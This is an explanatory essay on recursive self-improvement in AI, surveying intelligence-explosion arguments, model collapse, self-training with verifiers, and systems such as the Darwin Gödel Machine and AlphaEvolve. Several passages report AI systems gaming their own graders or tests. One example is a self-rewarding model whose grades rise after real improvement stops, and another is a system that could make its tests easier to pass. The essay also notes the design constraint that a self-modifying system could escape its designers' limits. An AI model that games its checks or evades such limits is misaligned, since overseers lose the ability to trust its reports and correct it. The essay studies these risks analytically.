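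Bostrom's example of an intelligence explosion requires recalcitrance, the effort needed for one more *unit* of ability, to fall as a system improves. Thorstad also objects that history shows recalcitrance rising, because chip research effort rose eighteenfold. But that figure measures the effort needed for one more *doubling* of capacity. Capacity that doubles every two years for 43 years grows about three-million-fold, so a doubling at the end added about three million times as many units as one at the start, and the effort per unit fell more than 100,000-fold. His objection works only if intelligence rises far less than hardware capacity does, which he claims separately, and that claim depends on the scale chosen to measure intelligence.

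### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves made an earlier argument about difficulty, in response to Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. They described a "complexity brake", meaning that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and the more complicated theories they need. Breakthroughs also come at irregular times, so progress in understanding the brain doesn't follow a smooth exponential curve.

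*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts, lists three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts says he gave too little support for this, because even if progress is slow and the goal is distant, we can't work out the arrival date without measuring both the speed and the distance.

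As Allen and Greaves used it, the brake delays the start of the loop and has little to do with how the loop behaves once it is running. They believed that nobody could write the software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, but engineers have since trained large language models on text without any such understanding.

Falling research productivity could also slow AI systems that later do research. But part of the decline is peculiar to people, who all start from nothing and take decades to train, whereas software can be copied with everything it has learned. Thorstad counts the difficulty of mastering a large stock of knowledge as one cause of the decline, and concedes that AI excels at mastering such knowledge. AI systems would still face the shortage of easy discoveries.

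### Intelligence and its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, that nobody can make a mind arbitrarily intelligent just by improving its brain. He saw intelligence as part of a larger system that includes a body, an upbringing, a culture and its tools, and he doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. His description of AI systems as "hyper specialized" is out of date now that general-purpose language models exist. Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

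To support his view, Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that this average includes worlds with no patterns, while our world has many. He gave the example of predicting a biased coin. Always assigning heads a 73 percent chance is ideal only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, so it can learn any bias from a few hundred flips. A person can also notice patterns that the rule misses, such as alternating heads and tails. One predictor can therefore be more general than another in our world, even if none is best in every possible world.

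Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs some experience of its environment, but says this doesn't mean it needs a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, far surpassed human players after three days of playing against itself. This is good evidence that a program can gain experience quickly, but only where a computer can simulate the whole environment, as it can with Go.

Chollet's argument about feedback is stronger. He observed that self-improving loops are common, such as robots making better robots and empires using their armies to conquer the means to raise larger ones. He thought such systems tend to show linear or S-shaped improvement because other parts become bottlenecks. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives an example of weak feedback. A manufacturer with costs of $10 million a year spends $5 million on research and becomes 3 percent more efficient. It saves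 $300,000 a year, so it needs more than 16 years to earn the money back and can't use the savings to fund ever faster research.

Yudkowsky answers that the world economy has grown exponentially because people deliberately find ways around bottlenecks. This refutes Chollet's claim that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor, but growth of a few percent a year is far slower than an explosion. Yudkowsky also broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, which he blames on human bureaucracies.

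He then imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, with access to computers but not to new physical experiments. He suggests that progress might be only 50 times as fast. That number is a guess, but even if a bottleneck removed 95 percent of the speed-up, the change would still be enormous. In an interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet agreed that recursive self-improvement is real and that one can accelerate any problem-solving process. He still objects that improving one part turns another into the bottleneck. That is a good reason to expect less speed than a simple feedback model predicts, but not a way to estimate how much less.

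### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, has tried to identify where the losses would occur. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in his newsletter Interconnects in March 2026, he says recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop that runs "without losing efficiency" and brings bigger gains each round. He agrees that AI models are becoming central to their own development, but he expects friction to make progress look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He also revives Allen's complexity brake.

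This last condition is stricter than necessary. If a trip around the loop would multiply ability by 1.3, and friction reduces that factor by a fifth, the factor is still 1.04 and the loop still amplifies, but much more slowly. Fifty trips would multiply ability by about 500,000 without friction and by about 7 with it. Lambert could therefore be right that there will be no fast takeoff even if the loop keeps amplifying.

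One of his frictions is organisational. AI companies have limited computing power, and their leaders decide who gets it. Lambert doubts that they would let AI systems experiment on their own with billions of dollars' worth of it, though he doesn't consider this friction large.

Lambert gives more weight to the diminishing value of extra *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40 well, but few could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day. Similar models also tend to suggest similar solutions. He therefore thinks it would be "nearly impossible" to direct 10,000 agents at one problem.

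Even if a company could run 10,000 copies of one system, they might be worth much less than 10,000 different researchers. In the online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini imagined duplicating a talented researcher called Ava. A company that keeps hiring people has to accept weaker candidates, but every copy of Ava is as good as the original and can learn new things. A reader replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots. These would do little harm with ten copies but could become a serious limit with thousands.

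Lambert's other main friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents can already run experiments to lower a model's *loss*, a number that measures how badly it predicts text. But a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful to people. Lambert says that in the later stages of training, more than 90 percent of the challenge is gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. The best researchers balance many measures of performance at once. He expects AI to level off at this kind of work because the goal is so broad.

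He compares the current excitement to the hype around AutoML, a field that tried to automate model design when he was a doctoral student. AutoML never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to replace the best AI researchers soon. His point about measures doesn't depend on that forecast. An agent that excels at raising a score will improve the next model only to the extent that the score reflects what makes a model better.

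## Why a loop that judges itself drifts, and why outside checks make progress uneven

Lambert's point about scores applies more strongly when a system scores itself. A language model can write its own training text, grade its own answers and learn from the grades, so the loop could run with no people and no outside data. In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, the computer scientist Hector Zenil (2026) argued that such a loop would not lead to an intelligence explosion, because nothing in it distinguishes a better model from a different one. He first published the argument in January 2026 and has since revised it heavily, withdrawing some of its strongest claims.

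### A model that copies itself

A language model assigns probabilities to possible texts, and training adjusts these probabilities to fit a collection of texts. Suppose the current model, with probabilities Q_t, wrote the whole collection. Training a successor Q then means minimising a quantity called the cross-entropy:

H(Q_t) + D(Q_t ‖ Q)

The first term is the entropy of the current model's output, a measure of its variety, and the successor can't change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly Q fits Q_t and is zero only when the two are identical. The ideal successor is therefore an exact copy. The formula has no term for truth, so with unlimited text and perfect training the loop stays where it started.

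A model trained on a limited sample of its predecessor's output drifts. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" 30 percent of the time, but by chance only 28 percent of the sampled answers are "yes". The successor learns 28 percent, and the next sample is about as likely to move that figure further from 30 percent as back toward it. An answer that drops out of a sample never returns, so variety declines. If each generation learns from N samples, the chance that two random outputs differ is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/N each round. With 1,000 samples, it halves in about 693 rounds.

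Zenil tested whether a loop could become more consistent without getting better by having three programs try to identify hidden rules that generate strings of zeros and ones. Each program started with the first eight bits of a string and added evidence over 14 rounds. The first program treated its own predictions as evidence. The second saw the true bit at a random position, and the third saw it at the position where it was least certain.

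| Source of new evidence | Agreement with accepted evidence | Accuracy on a 64-bit continuation | Rules identified exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own predictions | 100% | 53.8% | 1 of 48 |
| True bits, random positions | 100% | 99.0% | 42 of 48 |
| True bits, most uncertain positions | 100% | 100% | 48 of 48 |

The first program received no new information, so it was bound to fail, and we can learn little about language models from its low accuracy. The agreement column is more useful because it shows that all three programs agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so agreement could not be used to tell which of them were learning. The third program found the rule in fewer rounds than the second, an average of 5.04 against 7.25. Zenil sees this as a plausible source of positive feedback, since a more capable system could choose more informative tests.

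### How much outside data is enough

The first version of Zenil's paper claimed that decline is inevitable if the share of fresh outside data falls towards zero. We can check this with his own equations. Let P be the true distribution of texts and a_t the weight of outside data in round t. An ideal learner reproduces the mixture it trains on:

Q_{t+1} = a_t P + (1 − a_t) Q_t

Subtracting P from both sides gives

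Q_{t+1} − P = (1 − a_t)(Q_t − P)

Each round therefore leaves a fraction 1 − a_t of the previous error. After n rounds, the fraction of the original error left is

(1 − a_1)(1 − a_2) … (1 − a_n)

When a_t is small, the logarithm of 1 − a_t is close to −a_t. The product of the factors 1 − a_t therefore falls to zero if the weights a_t add up to infinity. If their sum is finite, some error remains permanently, unless one round uses only outside data.

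Suppose a_t = 1/(t + 1). The factors 1 − a_t are then 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, so the product of the first n factors is 1/(n + 1), which falls to zero as n grows. If a_t = 1/(t + 1)² instead, the factors are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and their product is (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)), which approaches one half.

| Weight of outside data in round t | Error left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the limit |
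|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 35% | 0.003% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 54.5% | 50.5% | 50% |

The share of outside data falls to zero in both the second and third rows, but the error persists only in the third, so a vanishing share is not enough to cause permanent error. In the revised version, Zenil accepts that the proportion at any one moment is "not decisive" and that the cumulative influence of outside data matters. He also says he does not claim that every self-training system collapses. The first version said that generative AI cannot produce truly new knowledge, but he no longer maintains that a neural network can't generate a novel proposition.

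The revised condition is also limited because it covers only the error present at the start, while real training adds new errors in every round. If these errors are independent and each has variance σ², giving outside data a weight of 1/(t + 1) still lets the total variance grow without limit, at about a third of the rate it would have with no outside data. A constant weight of 10 percent holds the variance at about 5.3σ². So a system that relies less and less on outside data would also have to make its training more and more precise to keep the variance bounded.

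### Model collapse, and how to avoid it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of decline in a language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 115 to 34. The model then went through the articles in blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and predicted the 64 tokens that follow each block. These predictions formed an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next model learned from that dataset and produced another, and so on.

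The models lost 20 to 28 points of perplexity on the real articles when the researchers kept none of the original data, but the loss was minor when each generation received a random tenth of it. The researchers called the decline *model collapse*. Rare content disappears first, and later the output can lose most of its variety. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the fifth generation wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages.

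This design discards earlier data in every round, whereas people who collect text from the internet usually add new text to old. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two practices in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by training successive models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model's stories either replaced the previous dataset or were added to all the earlier data, including the original stories. Replacement increased the error on unseen text for every model they tried, while accumulation left the error the same or lower. Models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the data with synthetic datasets as large as the accumulated ones, so the larger amount of data explains only part of the difference.

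They also proved a result for linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to data that earlier models generated. With replacement, the error after n rounds is n times the first model's error. With accumulation, it is the first model's error multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error has grown 100-fold with replacement but only 1.63-fold with accumulation. It grows less with accumulation because the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The original data's share of the total still falls towards zero.

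Later studies disagree about how far this result extends. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share approaches zero. But it compares a model trained on mixed data with one trained on the same amount of real data, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without limit. A model can do worse than one trained on real data without continuing to deteriorate. *Position* (2025) adds that keeping a fixed proportion of real data is enough to avoid collapse but isn't required.

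The type of synthetic data also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) finds that one round of large-scale training on synthetic text need not hurt performance, and that the right mixture can help considerably. But training on textbook-style synthetic text showed signs of collapse.

Model collapse therefore results from particular ways of handling data, and a competent developer can avoid it. But an intelligence explosion requires improvement, and even in the favourable proof, accumulating data only keeps the error within 1.64 times its starting value. To improve, the loop needs some way to select its better outputs. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites evidence that synthetic data that has passed a check can be much more useful than unchecked data, and in some settings better than the full human-written dataset.

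### Recognising a better answer

Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. A model can exploit this by generating many answers, choosing those it judges best and training on them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) calls the resulting improvement in average quality the *generation-verification gap*. The gap can be positive only if the model's answers vary and its judgement contains some information about their quality.

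In majority voting, a simple way to choose, the model answers the same question several times and picks the most common answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that on three test datasets, the majority answer was correct more often than a single answer. A model can therefore improve for a while using its own judgement. Zenil's result about exact copying doesn't apply, because the vote changes what the model learns from.

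This kind of improvement can run out, however. For example, a model might answer yes-or-no questions with 60 percent accuracy on three-quarters of them and 40 percent on the rest, for an average of 55 percent. Taking the majority of 15 answers to each question raises accuracy to 79 percent on the first group but lowers it to 21 percent on the second, for an average of 64 percent. As the model trains on majority answers, it becomes more likely to give the same answer every time. Its accuracy can rise to 75 percent, but by then every vote is unanimous and the model can't learn anything more from voting. It now gets the second group wrong every time, though it started out getting those questions right 40 percent of the time.

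In *self-rewarding* training, a model grades its own answers and then learns to get better grades. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reviewed 1,250 papers and found that training on self-generated data works when the answers can be checked and deteriorates when they can't. A model that rewards itself can learn to exploit weaknesses in its own grading, so its grades keep rising after real improvement has stopped.

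Revision without further training has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues cite a study of literary translation with nine language models and seven language pairs. Repeated revision improved fluency, style and terminology much more than faithfulness to the originals. It also moved the translations towards the revising model's way of writing. Zhang and colleagues add that models routinely fail to correct an error even when told exactly where it is.

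A second model can act as judge, but this helps less if both make the same mistakes. Zenil tested a group of language models on predicting digits and looked at the part of their behaviour that his set of possible rules could not explain. This part was more similar between models from the same family (correlation 0.47) than between different families (0.29). He calls the test exploratory, and some of the similarity may come from his method. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement between related models as independent confirmation.

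### Loops with an outside check

Some systems do improve without human data, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself. Zenil addressed this objection in the first version of his paper, arguing that such systems depend on a perfect verifier and that none exists for open-ended work in language, reasoning or the physical world.

The revised version gives a better answer and concedes more. In self-play, the program generates all the games, but fixed rules that it can't change determine who has won. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how confident the model is. If an AI tries to write faster code, someone can run the code and time it. A physical experiment can contradict the theory that inspired it. Zenil says that none of these loops is closed in the relevant sense. A highly autonomous system could run without human supervision and still have its ideas tested against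 something outside itself.

This concession leaves room for most versions of the singularity argument. Good imagined a machine that designs better machines, and people or machines can build and test each new design. Neither Good nor Chalmers said an explosion would come from a model imitating its own output. Zenil's mathematics is a good objection to the idea that language models could reach superintelligence just by training on their own text, but not to recursive self-improvement in general.

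Zenil does point out that these arguments usually assume, without saying so, that the tests stay reliable while the system changes. If a system can alter the tests, it may appear to improve because it has made them easier to pass. Even a test it can't alter may measure the wrong thing, as when a proof checker approves a valid proof of the wrong statement. Zenil suggests that keeping the tests independent may become harder than finding improvements. This is plausible, though he has no measurements of how either difficulty grows.

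He also says what would count against his view, such as a system that keeps making externally confirmed discoveries in changing fields without building models of how things work or testing its ideas independently.

### Progress where checking is cheap

If self-improvement depends on outside checks, it should go fastest where checks are quick, easy to run and hard to game. Chen and colleagues rank sources of feedback from formal verifiers, the strongest, down to a model's unaided assessment of its own work, and find that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this ranking. The evidence is fairly rough, because one person classified the papers and 74 percent of them were posted in 2026. Researchers may also choose to work in fields where a good check already exists, which would exaggerate the pattern.

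Checks are usually used in *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In mathematics, a program can give a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't, and for code it can run tests. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) credits such rewards with much of the recent progress in mathematics, code and reasoning. Open-ended writing has no such check, and models trained without one tend to write fluent but low-quality text.

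Researchers are trying to build substitutes for outside checks. *Writing-Zero* (2025) first trains a model to criticise and compare pairs of texts, then uses its judgments to train a writing model. *Aligning Autoresearch* instead aims to learn a reward that recognises expert writing. A learned judge makes checking easier, but the writing model may learn to produce text that scores well with the judge and would not impress a good reader.

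Some parts of AI research are also easier to check than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with making trained models run efficiently than with designing new architectures, where ideas take more resources to test. The loop may therefore speed up some of the work that produces the next model and leave other parts nearly as slow as before.

### Does training on checkable tasks help elsewhere?

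Uneven checking would matter less if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to everything else. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about 4 billion parameters. Their main training runs all used the same learning algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, and differed only in the type of prompt and the source of the reward. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from the web (mostly about science and technology) or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier, which checked the final answer, or a *reward model*, which was trained on human preferences and scored the whole response.

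In the table, MATH500 tests mathematics and HumanEval tests programming. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test open-ended conversation, and their scores show how often another language model preferred the tested model's answers to a reference model's. All figures are percentages.

| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
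| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics improved conversation a great deal. On Arena-Hard, it produced 71 percent of the gain that chat training did, and on AlpacaEval 2 it produced 45 percent. This is evidence against the purest form of a narrow explosion, in which AI gets much better only at checkable work. But some of the gain may be shallow, because the starting model had no training as an assistant and may have improved partly by learning to give complete answers.

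More checkable data didn't close the remaining gap. General-Reasoner-4B, a 2025 model, trained with a verifier on 230,000 questions from many subjects, 46 times as many prompts as in the runs above. It scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, about the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. This result makes a narrow explosion more plausible. If it holds for larger models, a loop that trains only on checkable tasks could improve broader abilities once, after which they would lag behind the checkable ones.

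Even checkable skills did not all improve together. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, training on mathematics with a verifier left the score unchanged at 43.4 percent. Training on web questions with a verifier lowered it to 38.9 percent, although General-Reasoner-4B reached 50.0 percent. A narrow explosion could therefore leave out some skills even when their answers can be checked.

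Skills also carried over in the other direction. Chat training with a reward model, which used no correct answers, did almost as well on MATH500 and HumanEval as mathematics training with a verifier. The gap was larger on problems from AIME, a harder competition, where verifier training scored 14.3 percent and chat training scored 11.7. This suggests that a developer may not have to give up much narrow ability to get broad ability. But the reward model had learned from human judgements, so the chat run still relied on an outside check that people had supplied in advance. Such a check could become less reliable as the model being trained learns to exploit it.

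Imitation did much worse than either kind of reward. When Yin and colleagues trained the starting model to copy 5,000 worked solutions to math problems, its MATH500 score fell to 65.8 and its Arena-Hard score slipped to 25.5.

The study has clear limits as evidence about an intelligence explosion. A typical run took about three hours on eight graphics processors, and the improved model did not design a successor. The conversation scores also depend on ratings from another language model. Yin and colleagues tried to correct for answers that win through length and formatting, and chat training still beat mathematics training on Arena-Hard by 77.0 to 62.8. They didn't test whether getting better at AI research makes a system better at other work, which is the link that matters most for the singularity argument.

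### A narrow explosion

Chalmers left open which other abilities would improve as systems got better at designing better systems. Cunningham and colleagues turn this question into a model in which only narrow capability feeds back into AI research, while broad capability determines economic output. Algorithmic efficiency, the A of the growth equation, can therefore sustain its own acceleration while broad capability lags behind.

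How far broad capability lags depends on the *pass-through*, the percentage rise in broad capability for each one percent rise in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose the returns exponent r is 1.5. A tenfold rise in efficiency then makes efficiency's growth rate about 3.2 times as high. If the pass-through stays the same, broad capability also grows 3.2 times as fast. But if the pass-through has fallen to a fifth of its earlier value, broad capability grows at only about 63 percent of its earlier rate. If the pass-through varies as efficiency to the power s, broad capability's growth rate rises only when r + s is above 1. An explosion in AI research could therefore coincide with slowing progress elsewhere.

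Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the pass-through might fall because larger models might come to surpass people at optimising algorithms while a shortage of data holds them back in other practical fields. Computers already surpass people at many well-defined optimisation problems. The researchers admit that the sharp line between narrow and broad is a strong simplification. They think that, in practice, a narrow acceleration could extend to much of mathematics and coding and have some effect on the economy, and that progress might eventually spread to tasks that are harder to check.

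Two of the paper's authors returned to this possibility in a note for METR, a research group that assesses risks from advanced AI. They list reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, including that AI capabilities may be specific to research and development, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) also leaves open whether advances in AI research will lead to broader gains.

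A narrow explosion could sustain itself only if it covered enough of the work of AI research. That work includes choosing which problems to pursue, and Chen and colleagues note that a better verifier doesn't help with choosing what to evaluate. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports a similar concern from interviews, that models with uneven abilities could get stuck in the areas where they are weak. If AI research depends on those areas, the loop would slow down even while the checkable parts of the work kept getting faster.

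## Systems designed or shown to improve themselves within bounds

Engineers who build self-improving systems usually decide in advance which parts a system may change and what counts as an improvement. Many of these systems improve for a while, but it is harder to explain why they stop. Improvements may no longer lead to further improvements, or a part that the designers kept fixed may limit the rest of the system.

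### A machine that learns from surprise

*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes AERA (Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture), a control system intended eventually for robots, power grids and other machinery that must cope with unforeseen conditions. Its designers write only a small "seed" containing some basic commands, a few goals and a little initial knowledge, and AERA writes the rest of its program from experience.

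That program is a large collection of small *models*, each linking a cause to an effect. If AERA observes the cause, the model predicts the effect. If the effect is one of AERA's goals, the model turns the cause into a sub-goal. Learning begins with a surprise, when a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly. AERA then searches recent events for possible causes and adds new models based on its guesses. It rates each model by a simple formula:

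reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

A model that was right on its only try scores 0.5, while one that was right 90 times out of 100 scores 0.89. AERA tends to run reliable models first and deletes models that fail too often, so it can try a bad guess without much harm.

In one example, AERA has to work out which buses go to the university. Two yellow number 19 buses with different licence plates go there, so AERA forms a more general rule that ignores the plate. A yellow 14 and a yellow 15 do not, so being yellow is not enough. The process is recursive because better models produce better plans, which direct AERA's attention to the events that matter for its goals, and AERA can learn better models from those events.

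Nivel and colleagues accepted several bounds on AERA. The designers set its mission, and it can't rewrite the part that manages its motivations, because it might then escape their constraints. The *executive*, the program that runs the models, also stays fixed. AERA never has enough computing power, memory, time or knowledge to process everything, so the researchers expected its best effort rather than optimal behaviour.

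The researchers tested AERA on conversation by having it watch two people hold an interview as animated figures in a virtual room, then take over either role. In the first experiment, one person told the other to move cubes and spheres around a table, and AERA watched for about two and a half minutes, or 17 turns. In the second, the interview was about recycling and used a vocabulary of 100 words. AERA was given no grammar and watched about 8,000 turns over 20 hours. The researchers found no errors in its behaviour after either period. AERA had seen an interviewer cut someone off near the end to finish on time, but it had never seen a person give overlong answers to the first questions. When someone did, it interrupted because it predicted that the interview would overrun.

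AERA learned an impressive amount from a small seed, but this is weak evidence of recursive self-improvement. The researchers measured AERA's performance after it had finished watching, and did not test whether early learning sped up later learning. AERA could also build models of its own operation, but the version they tested didn't use this ability. It also lacked curiosity, so it could not design experiments to fill gaps in its knowledge. Once it could conduct the interview without errors, the task gave it nothing further to improve.

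### The price of proof

One of the co-authors, Jürgen Schmidhuber, had already proposed a much stricter kind of self-improver, the *Gödel machine*, in 2003. It has one program that solves tasks and another that searches for proofs. It changes its own code only after proving that the change will serve its original goals better than continuing to search for other changes. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains that the machine can revise even its proof searcher. The Gödel machine therefore needs fewer frozen parts than AERA, but it requires a proof for every change.

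According to Nivel and colleagues, that guarantee is probably too hard to obtain in practice. Either the programmer has to supply very powerful axioms, which takes enormous foresight, or the machine has to search through so many possible proofs that it may never finish. The proof also has to show that all the later changes made possible by the first one will be beneficial. Even a small change is hard to assess in advance. For example, a seemingly helpful tool for running tests can confuse a coding system that works differently from the setup the tool was designed for.

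Nobody had built a Gödel machine by 2013, and later projects with similar names replaced proofs with tests. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) gives another reason to be wary of guarantees. It proves that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every system, whether that system is generally intelligent, and concludes that self-improvement schemes in which a system certifies its own general intelligence are "ill-posed".

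A self-improving system doesn't have to determine whether every possible change would help. It can accept only changes it can prove useful, and so miss many good ones, or it can test changes and accept some harmful ones. Its ability can still compound without proof, as long as the gains outweigh the losses. For example, if 60 percent of the changes that pass the test raise ability by 5 percent and the other 40 percent lower it by 3 percent, ability doubles about every 41 accepted changes.

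### Rewriting the program around a model

Zhang, Hu and colleagues took the second route in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). They started with a *coding agent*, a language model connected to a program, called the *harness*, that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, an agent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its harness. The new version then takes a coding test. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive of all the earlier versions. The system picks the next agent to modify from this archive, favouring those that have high scores and have produced few new versions.

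Only the harness changes. The language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment), the tests and the rules for managing the archive stay the same. The researchers ran 80 rounds over about two weeks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an agent can fix problems in existing Python software, the best score rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Among other changes, the agents gained more precise editing tools and began to make several attempts at a task and choose the best one.

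A comparison run shows that some of this improvement was recursive. Progress was good at first but soon tapered off when the original agent made all the modifications, and it continued for longer when the improved agents modified themselves. Better agents were therefore also better at making agents, which is the feedback that Good's argument requires. The archive also helped, because the best agent's line of descent passed through versions that scored worse than their parents in rounds 4 and 56, and a rule that kept only immediate improvements would have ended that line.

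The experiment doesn't show that progress sped up. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe the improvement as continuous, but they leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains. They also assume that an agent with a higher test score is better at modifying code. Some of the gains carried over to a test that the agent had not practised on. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot made a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20 to 24.5 percent.

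Several similar systems report higher scores. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to modify by looking at how well its descendants perform, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists the results of several such projects:

- The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), developed at about the same time as the Darwin Gödel Machine, edits its own code without keeping a varied archive. It went from 17 to 53 percent on part of SWE-bench Verified.
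- Wang and colleagues, who built the Huxley-Gödel Machine, reached 56.7 percent on a set of 60 tasks from the same test.
- Liu and colleagues reached 78.3 percent on 60 tasks and 93.3 percent on Polyglot with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 language model.

The projects used different models and different selections of tasks, so these figures don't show one loop getting stronger. Liu's high score may come more from the newer model than from self-modification, and a final score can't separate the two. Small tests are also noisy. A score of 56.7 percent on 60 tasks means 34 solved, and chance alone could easily change that by three or four. Another 2026 system, AIDE², has a better safeguard against agents that adapt to the test, because it keeps a change only after a hidden evaluation.

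### Improving the tools of AI development

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that combines language models with automatic evaluators to find better algorithms. A person describes the problem and supplies a starting program and an evaluator. Language models then alter some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the results, and the best ones are used in the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how this process repeats the basic steps of natural selection and has produced new mathematical constructions.

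AlphaEvolve changes candidate programs but not its own language models or search method. A single run is therefore ordinary optimisation, and its curve shows how close one program has come to the best solution the search can find. The recursion comes from how Google uses the results. Chen and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found faster code for matrix multiplication, a better way of scheduling work in data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips. These can all make the next AI system cheaper to develop, and that system may find further savings. But any one piece of code can run only so fast on a given chip, so the loop can continue only if there are new things to optimise.

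People still do a lot of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scoring methods that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The evaluator can score thousands of programs automatically, but someone first has to work out what it should reward. The search method is easier to reproduce. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

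Researchers have since applied such loops to AI training. The strongest published example in the survey by Chen and colleagues is A-Evolve-Training, which ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model. It proposed changes to the data and the training method, launched the runs, and used the results to choose what to keep. It completed four rounds over several weeks without human involvement. The final model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth out of about 4,000.

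During the run, the system's internal measure of progress kept reaching new highs while the external score did not change. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. This is a promising sign for such loops, because a loop that keeps using a bad measure can waste all its later effort. But the system could detect the problem only because it had an external score to compare with, and people had chosen both the objective and the range of permitted changes. Four rounds are also too few to show whether the gains were growing or shrinking.

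### What improves, and who validates it

Chen and colleagues sort their 1,250 papers by two questions. The first is what the system improves:

| What improves | Examples | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in use | Revised answers, a new harness, stored skills | 393 |
| The model, through training | Learning from its own solutions or from self-play | 340 |
| The evaluator | Better judges, checkers and scoring rules | 318 |
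| The research process | AlphaEvolve, automated scientists | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. The second question is who validates an improvement. A person can review every change, an automatic signal can evaluate the changes while people audit the results, or the system can validate and apply its changes with no human review. Most of the work uses an automatic signal with human audits.

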